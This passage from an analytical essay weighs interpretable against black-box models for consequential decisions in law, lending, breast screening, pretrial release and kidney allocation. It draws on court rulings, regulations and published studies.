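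Developers of medical software in the United States have a different incentive. Congress decided in 2016 that some software for doctors is not a medical device, so the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) doesn't review it. To qualify, the software must let the doctor independently review the basis for its recommendation, so that she doesn't rely primarily on that recommendation. Software that analyses medical images can't qualify, so a mammography network remains a device no matter how well its results are explained.

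The FDA revised its guidance on this exemption in January 2026. It had expected exempt software to offer a doctor several options, but now says it generally won't enforce device rules when software gives a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate. The doctor must still be able to review the basis for the recommendation.

The exemption gives developers a good commercial reason to make models readable, but it also lets a readable tool reach patients with less outside scrutiny than an opaque one. The exemption is based on the assumption that a doctor who can review the basis for a recommendation will notice a mistake. In the apartment-price experiments, however, people who could see a model's weights were worse at correcting one of its obvious errors. A hospital should therefore ask for the same local validation whether or not the FDA reviewed the tool.

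### Laws that limit automation

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorized by law or based on the person's explicit consent. A company relying on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Article 22 therefore restricts models that only advise much less than models that decide alone.

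Lenders and credit agencies could once use that difference to avoid responsibility. The agency would say that it only produced a score and the lender decided, while the lender had little idea how the agency calculated it. In its December 2023 ruling on SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, the Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Article 22 therefore applies to the agency even when a loan officer makes the final decision, if the officer nearly always follows the score.

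Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned the use of AI systems to predict, solely from profiling or personality traits, whether a person will commit a crime. The ban doesn't cover systems that support a human assessment already based on objective facts linked to a criminal activity.

The word "solely" leaves room for many risk scores, since most of them include past offences. Rudin's rule list shows how hard the boundary could be to apply. Its first rule uses only sex and age, while its third uses only the number of prior offences. If a European authority treated the list as an AI system for predicting crime, the first rule would be much harder to defend than the third, even though both are readable and belong to the same model.

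France's Constitutional Council made the legality of automated decisions depend more directly on interpretability. In June 2018 it approved a law that let public bodies make some individual decisions by algorithm alone. But it required the responsible official to understand the algorithm and any changes to it well enough to explain to the person affected, in detail and intelligibly, how it had worked in their case. It concluded that public bodies may not rely solely on algorithms that can revise their own rules without the official's control and validation.

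A model that learns from past records and is then frozen does not revise its own rules in use, so descriptions of the decision as a ban on machine learning in French administration overstate it. A frozen black box would still have to meet the requirement of a detailed explanation, which a three-rule list would meet far more easily. Of all these rules, the French one comes closest to requiring an interpretable model, but only for decisions in which no person takes part.

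American courts have been more tolerant of opaque scores in criminal cases, where the stakes are higher than in most lending. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Eric Loomis challenged a Wisconsin court's use of his COMPAS score at sentencing. He argued that he could not test the score's accuracy because the company kept its method secret. He also objected that the score relied on information about groups and took account of sex. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected his challenge, holding that judges may consider the score if it does not determine the sentence. It required written warnings about the secrecy of the method, the reliance on group data and doubts about the score's treatment of minorities.

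Loomis could check the answers recorded about him, which gave him some protection against typing errors, but not how the formula combined them. A person refused a credit card in the United States is entitled to the principal reasons behind the score, while Loomis had to accept a secret calculation in a decision about his liberty. The court relied on the judge to weigh the score properly, but the warnings don't solve the problem Rudin raised of how to adjust a score whose calculation is secret.

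### Whether human review protects anyone

Article 22 and *Loomis* both rely on a person to keep decisions from resting on the model alone. In a 2022 study of 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms, Ben Green argues that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them, such as spotting and overriding bad predictions. He also argues that the policies make matters worse, because they give officials and vendors a reason to adopt faulty algorithms and let them blame the person overseeing the algorithm when something goes wrong.

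There is good evidence for the first flaw. Clinicians followed biased models even when heat maps showed the bias, and most of the judges in Angelova and colleagues' study did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Working conditions can make review even weaker. An officer who has to confirm 160 refusals in an eight-hour day has three minutes for each, and if the screen shows only a score, the officer has nothing to review. The Dutch officials who received flagged benefit claims were in much the same position.

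To prevent token review, European regulators' guidance on Article 22 requires a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the decision. Someone who routinely approves the output doesn't count. This is a better test than whether a person is present, but it doesn't cover accuracy, since a competent reviewer with full authority may overturn the wrong cases.

Green's objection is weaker against reviews requested by the affected person. An officer who looks again at the same file and the same score has no new information, so there is little reason to expect a better decision. But when a woman produces payslips showing that she earned nothing in a given fortnight, the reviewer learns something the formula didn't use and has a definite question to answer. Carney's tribunal worked this way and reached the right result in the cases before it. However, many people never appeal, because they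 don't know that a decision is wrong or don't have the time.

An institution can test whether its officers' review catches wrong refusals by mixing, say, 200 files with known errors into the refusals they check and counting how many they correct. If they correct 20, the review catches a tenth of such errors, and the institution should not present it as a safeguard. The test should also include correct refusals, since officers who reversed everything would score perfectly on the errors. For appeals, the useful figures are how many people receive a usable notice, how many challenge the decision, how long they wait and how often they succeed.

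Green would put the burden of proof on the agency. Before adopting an algorithm, it would have to show that using one is appropriate at all and that its proposed human oversight works. The public could then review its case. This resembles what Wang and colleagues want, and it is more demanding than anything in the American guidance. If tests showed that reviewers make a good model's decisions worse, the agency would face an uncomfortable choice between letting the model decide alone, with a strong right of appeal, and no longer using it. Keeping ineffective reviewers would deprive the people affected of the model's accuracy without giving them the benefit of a person's judgement.

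## Choosing among the options, worked through four decisions

An agency that has tested its reviewers still has to decide what kind of model they should review, or whether to use one at all. Five questions follow from the arguments so far. Their order below combines positions held by Rudin, London, Wang and their critics, but none of them proposed it, and nobody has tested it as a procedure.

| Question | Answer that points to no automation | Answer that points to an interpretable model | Answer that points to a validated black box |
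|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Does the target measure what matters, and does predicting it show what to do? | No | Yes | Yes |
| 2. Does the institution owe people the exact reasons? | Yes, from a person who can answer questions | Yes | No, a correct result matters more |
| 3. How large is the accuracy gap, counted in decisions? | Neither model beats staff or a simple rule | Small | Large, in errors that do serious harm |
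| 4. Do outcomes arrive quickly and often, and does the decision leave them unaltered? | No, and experts couldn't judge a model's rules either | Only partly, but experts can check the rules against what they know | Yes |
| 5. Who would notice an error, and can anyone undo it? | Nobody would notice, and the harm is permanent | Someone who reads the rules or the reasons | Someone who doesn't rely on the model, in time to put it right |

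The target comes first because neither readability nor validation can fix a bad one, as the healthcare cost model showed. Wang's rubric is a good way to test a developer's answer.

Reasons come before accuracy because a right to reasons would mean little if any slightly more accurate black box could override it. The right can't be absolute, though. If an interpretable model would miss many more cancers than a black box, most patients would probably prefer the correct diagnosis.

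The accuracy gap comes next because it is fairly easy to measure and often settles the choice. If the gap is negligible, the institution can take the interpretable model, as Rudin's first mandate would require, without asking how well it could monitor a black box. The last two questions are about whether the institution could still trust an accuracy figure after deployment.

A good answer to a later question can't make up for a bad target. Lukas builds a similar veto into the Regime Index, where documented change over time rules out a "stable" rating whatever the total score.

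### When good performance is enough

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed a shorter test. They think people can do without an explanation if a bad result has no significant consequences, or if researchers have studied the problem so well and validated the system so thoroughly in real use that people trust it despite its imperfections. Their examples are ad servers, postal code sorting and aircraft collision avoidance.

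In other cases, they argue, people need explanations because nobody has fully specified what the system should do. They distinguish this incompleteness from uncertainty. An estimate of a missile's position may be uncertain, but we can handle that uncertainty mathematically. A medical system that aims only to control cholesterol, without considering whether patients will keep taking the drug, has an incomplete goal, and calculating its error will not reveal the omission.

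The five questions cover both of their conditions, but neither condition is sufficient on its own. A lender would have to give reasons even if its model had been extensively validated. An explanation might reveal that the cholesterol system ignores whether patients take the drug, but the hospital would still have to change the target.

*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) objects that the list of examples leaves out who wants the explanation. The public may not care how a postal sorter works, but the engineer who has to debug it does. An institution should therefore ask separately what explanation it owes the applicant, the staff who act on the output, and the auditor.

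Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, also allow exceptions, but narrower ones. They think interpretability is probably unnecessary when the stakes are low, when people can check or change the output afterwards (such as an outline of the heart's chambers on a scan), or when the explanation would be trivial and the model is 100% reliable. They would still want a very reliable self-driving car to be interpretable, because otherwise nobody could say what had gone wrong after a crash.

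This is hard to reconcile with Doshi-Velez and Kim's example of collision avoidance. Rudin and colleagues seem right about rare disasters, since an investigator can't tell from a low accident rate what to repair. Where errors are frequent and small, an institution can learn most of what it needs by counting them.

### A break-even calculation

The figures in this calculation are an illustration, not an estimate. Suppose a black box is right 1.4 percentage points more often than a readable model, which saves 140 errors in every 10,000 decisions. Either model might also have a serious fault, such as the asthma rule. If nobody detects the fault, it adds 1,000 errors over the same 10,000 decisions. The black box comes out ahead only if

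errors saved > extra chance of an undetected fault × errors the fault adds

With these figures, the black box keeps its advantage only if 140 exceeds 1,000 times the extra chance that it has a hidden fault, so that extra chance must be below 14 percentage points. If the readable model has a 5% chance of a hidden fault, the black box's chance must be below 19%.

Nobody has measured these chances. An experiment with planted faults, like the one proposed earlier, could give a first estimate. Hidden faults do occur. Lukas describes a complex model of psychiatric readmission that beat a simpler one on held-out data. Later analysis showed that the complex model had learned administrative cues, such as medication times that tracked nurses' shift changes.

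The result depends heavily on how long a fault lasts. If monitoring catches it after 1,000 decisions, it adds only about 100 errors. The black box would then make fewer errors overall even if it were certain to have the fault and the readable model certain not to, so fast feedback can make up for much of a model's opacity. But the calculation treats all errors as equal, and a fault like the asthma rule concentrates them on one group of patients, who can be worse off even when the average error rate is lower.

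### A consumer loan

Repayment is a good target for a lender to predict because it is close to what the lender cares about, and a high risk of default is a clear reason to refuse a loan. Wang and colleagues list future salary as another possible target for the online lender Upstart. Salary is a worse target because a careful borrower on a low wage may repay more reliably than a careless one on a high wage.

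An additive model also makes it easier to give refused applicants the accurate reasons that American law requires.

The accuracy gap on the card-default data was only 0.002 in AUC, which gives little reason to prefer a black box. Among 10,000 applicants, 1,000 of whom would default, the boosted trees would catch about four more defaulters than the interpretable model if the lender set each model to refuse 10% of the good borrowers. This estimate uses the same bell-curve approximation as the one for Mirai.

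Loan outcomes take a long time to arrive, and the lender never sees them for the people it refuses. If credit data go out of date as quickly as Lukas guesses, a lender that waits for three-year loans to finish may always be training on old data. In the LendingClub test, the boosted trees lost 0.020 of AUC on later loans, about half as much as the neural network, so the kind of black box matters too. Simple models aren't always steadier. In the published results on predicting income that Lukas compared, complex models held up better than simple ones as the population changed, although those data date from 1994.

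An applicant who is given accurate reasons for a refusal can notice a mistake in her file, and the lender can then reverse the decision. This matters more when no loan officer is involved, and Upstart has said it fully automates about three quarters of its loans.

The lender should use an additive model, explain its decisions from the model's curves, and approve a small random share of the applicants it would otherwise refuse. A black box might be worth using if it were much more accurate, for example if records of bank transactions let it avoid 100 more wrong decisions per 10,000 than the additive model, and if the lender could prove its explanations accurate. If every lender bought the same score, applicants would need a stronger right of appeal whichever model produced it.

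The same bank could reasonably use a black box to spot card fraud. A customer can confirm or deny a suspicious payment within minutes, and the bank can unblock the card at once. Criminals also change their methods quickly, so the bank needs constant feedback from customers anyway.

### A screening mammogram

Screening looks for a cancer that is already there, and when an image looks suspicious, the clear next step is for the clinic to call the woman back for more tests. Cancer is an imperfect target because some tumours would never have caused harm, but it is a much better proxy for harm than an arrest is for danger.

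A woman screened for breast cancer needs a correct result more than an explanation of how the AI read her images, but the staff who see her next need to know where to look. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports that the software of Britain's National Health Service (NHS) required a reason for each recall, which the AI system tested did not provide.

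That system came from Google, and Google researchers took part in the study. On 115,973 past mammograms from five NHS services, it flagged 54.1% of the cancers that doctors found within 39 months, while the first human reader flagged 43.7%. For every 10,000 women, it would flag about 18 more women with cancer and recall about 100 more women in total. No model as readable as a points score can read a mammogram, so rejecting the black box would mean losing this gain. Rudin and colleagues exempt a report of "no lesion" from explanation, assuming a completely reliable system. This one falls far short of that, having flagged only a quarter of the cancers that surfaced between screenings.

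Biopsies confirm or rule out most suspected cancers soon after a recall, and reading the image doesn't change whether a tumour is there. Some faults show up even sooner. Kelly and colleagues ran the system silently at 12 London sites in 2023, with thresholds based on images from 2016. Within about two weeks they could see that it would recall far too many women:

| | AI recall rate, first threshold | First reader | AI recall rate, new threshold | First reader |
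|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service 1 | 11.3% | 3.8% | 6.7% | 4.7% |
| Service 2 | 12.3% | 5.3% | 10% | 4.7% |

The system still ranked images as well as before, with an AUC of 0.98 for cancers found at screening, so checking AUC alone would have missed the problem. The recall rate revealed it without the need to wait for diagnoses, and the silent run produced only 73 of those. A slow decline would be much harder to detect because the figures varied widely from week to week.

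The right choice can also depend on the X-ray machine. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, applied a commercial system to 22,673 Swiss mammograms from three kinds of machine. With a single threshold, it caught 90.5% of cancers on the Siemens and GE machines but only 65.7% on the Philips one. The Philips images included just 35 cancers, so the true figure could be anywhere from 48% to 81%. A separate threshold for the Philips machine raised the figure to 77.1%, but radiologists working without AI had caught 94.3% of the same cancers. A clinic could have suspected the problem before any diagnosis, because the typical score was 3 on Philips images and 8 to 10 on the others.

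The choice between vendors may matter less than this local work. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares four systems on Norwegian screening data, and their AUCs all lie between 0.921 and 0.928.

Radiologists can notice many of the system's errors if they still read the images themselves, and further tests can correct a false alarm. When Kelly and colleagues simulated using the system in place of the second reader, with a panel to settle disagreements, total reading time fell by 32%, although the panel's work grew by 60%. A missed cancer is harder to correct, so MASAI's count of interval cancers is especially valuable. Gommers and colleagues report that 38 of the interval cancers in the AI group were at least stage T2 (larger than about two centimetres), against 48 in the other group. They did not test whether this difference could be due to chance.

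A screening programme should therefore use a validated black box to sort and mark images, keep radiologists reading them, and set the threshold separately for each kind of machine after a silent run. It should not use the system on any machine where the system does worse than the radiologists. MASAI would not be enough evidence to let the system clear women without a human reader.

### Release before trial

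Arrests and missed court dates are poor measures of danger, and even a perfect forecast of a missed date wouldn't show whether the defendant needs a reminder, a lift to court or to be detained. The court's response can also change the outcome. A 2016 study cited by Wang and colleagues found that setting higher bail can make reoffending more likely.

The answer to the first question is therefore enough to rule out detaining people on a predicted risk, and the answers to the others don't change that conclusion. A defendant has a stronger claim to exact reasons than a loan applicant does, and black-box models are not known to be more accurate for this decision. Wrongful detentions are also hard to detect and impossible to undo.

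Judges would still need guidance, which could come from the published release rule for minor offences suggested earlier, combined with court reminders.

A court could still use a readable score to speed up releases. If a low score led to release within hours and a high score had no effect, an error would leave the defendant no worse off, though the court would have to watch for more missed court dates. The case for wider use would be stronger if a randomized trial showed that a locally tested score led to fewer days in jail than the published rule, with no more missed dates or violence. A trial that showed only better predictions shouldn't change the answer.

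### Kidneys from deceased donors

About 30% of the kidneys recovered from deceased donors in the United States in 2023 were never transplanted, despite the long waiting list. The organization handling a kidney offers it to patients in a fixed order of priority, and the kidney deteriorates while hospitals decline it. The organization can instead depart from this order and offer the kidney to a hospital that is likely to accept it. This may save the kidney, but it passes over patients with higher priority.

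*When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* describes a system for choosing between the two. It predicts the probability p that someone will accept the kidney within the first 100 offers. The researchers count keeping a hard-to-place kidney on the list as a cost of 1, and needlessly moving an easy one off the list as a cost of β. The expected costs are then

keep to the list: 1 − p

leave the list: βp

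Keeping to the list is at least as good as leaving it when 1 − p ≤ βp, or p ≥ 1/(1 + β). The researchers set β at 0.5, which makes saving a kidney twice as important as protecting the order and puts the threshold at two thirds. A kidney with a 60% chance of early acceptance should leave the list, because the expected loss is 0.40 for keeping to it and 0.30 for leaving. At 70% the losses are 0.30 and 0.35, so the kidney should stay. Data cannot establish the right β, and an organization that thought the two errors equally bad would set it at 1, which lowers the threshold to one half and keeps both kidneys on the list.

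Each readable rule comes with a 99% confidence interval for the share of the kidneys it covers that have an early taker. The system uses the rule to decide a case only if the whole interval lies on one side of the threshold. One rule covers kidneys with a very poor donor score, heavy scarring and damaged blood vessels. Its interval runs from 3% to 7%, so the system removes these kidneys from the list. Another covers kidneys with a good donor score but some scarring. Its interval runs from 49% to 71%, which includes the threshold, so the system doesn't use that rule.

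The system combines the rules of a single decision tree with 80 rules extracted from a random forest. If both sets support the same action, or one does and the other is inconclusive, the system takes that action. It defers the case if both are inconclusive or if they conflict. On 21,574 test kidneys, it resolved 93.5% and deferred 6.5%. In practice a person would decide the deferred cases, but in the test boosted trees decided them.

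The accuracies were 0.788 for the tree, 0.801 for the full random forest and 0.815 for the boosted trees. The break-even calculation used the 1.4-point gap between the last two, although the full forest is not a readable model. The combined system, in which the boosted trees decided the deferred cases, scored 0.802, so it would make about 130 more errors per 10,000 kidneys than the boosted trees alone.

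Those extra errors are not spread evenly:

| How the rules handled the kidney | Share of kidneys | Accuracy of the rules | Accuracy of boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sources agreed | 79.4% | 0.849 | 0.853 |
| Only the tree decided | 7.8% | 0.565 | 0.658 |
| Only the forest's rules decided | 6.4% | 0.606 | 0.653 |
| Deferred | 6.5% | none | 0.704 |

Where both sources agreed, the readable rules sacrificed almost no performance. Where only one source decided, they did little better than a coin toss, so the headline figure of 93.5% makes them look more dependable than they are. The system should probably defer those cases too. In the researchers' test, a stricter version that does so deferred 20.6% of kidneys, and its average cost was 3.1% above that of the boosted trees, compared with 9.1% for the main version. An organization with enough staff should prefer the stricter version.

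Deferral lets an institution judge accuracy case by case instead of choosing one kind of model for every kidney. It works only if the people who receive the hard cases do better on them than the rules would have. The study can't show whether they do, because no person decided any of those cases.

Because the rules were readable, the researchers could have an AI agent compare 113 of them with medical literature. The agent recommended keeping 62, sending 43 to doctors and considering the opposite action for eight. Rudin and colleagues point out that an interpretable model can give people reason to distrust it as well as to trust it. But the agent itself chose most of the literature and the criteria, so the comparison was only a demonstration.

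The eight reversals also show how easily people can confuse the target with the construct. Six concerned kidneys with acute injury, which recent studies suggest can work well after transplant. The agent proposed keeping them on the list. But the model predicts whether hospitals will accept a kidney, not whether it will work. A good kidney that hospitals tend to refuse may need to leave the list to avoid being wasted.

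Reading the rules also reveals that one of them applies only to kidneys recovered up to 2019, so it can never apply to a future case. The researchers included the year because practice had changed, with early acceptance falling from 72% in 2016–2019 to 58% in 2023–2025. But they split the donors at random, so the test kidneys came from the same years as the training kidneys. The rules might well perform worse on kidneys from a later period.

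All the evidence is retrospective, and the model learned from hospitals' actual decisions, which may not have been the right ones. The researchers also excluded donors whose records showed that an organization had departed from the list order. Yu, Husain and colleagues (2026) report in *Expedited Transplant Allocation Using a Paired Kidney Cohort* that transplants allocated out of order made up 22.6% of deceased-donor transplants in 2024, so the exclusion removes a large part of current practice.

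Yu and colleagues also show why leaving the decision to people is not obviously safer. They studied pairs of kidneys from the same donor, one placed through the list and the other outside it. In 2020 organizations typically left the list at position 393, but by 2024 they left it at position 28. Neither kidney quality nor timing appeared to explain the decision. Among recipients who had been on dialysis, those who received a kidney outside the list had typically spent 2.7 years on dialysis, compared with 4.7 years for those who received one through the list. Recipients outside the list were also more likely to have private insurance.

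The patients an organization passes over don't find out, and sometimes their hospitals don't either. That makes a strong case for published rules, which would let an auditor check whether a kidney qualified to be offered out of list order. A black box would make this check much harder, even if it were slightly more accurate.

The possible benefit is large. Of the 2,738 unused kidneys with an acceptable donor score, the system flagged 1,920 for faster placement. Each would still have needed a willing hospital and a suitable patient. The system would also have taken about 2,400 kidneys off the list even though they would have been accepted within 100 offers.

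For now, the rules are good enough to advise staff but not to make the decision. Organizations should first run them on new donors without showing staff the results. Once staff act on the advice, they can no longer learn whether a kidney taken off the list would have been accepted early if it had stayed. A trial could address this by randomly keeping some of the flagged kidneys near the threshold on the list. It should measure how many kidneys are transplanted, how long they last and how many patients lose their turn.
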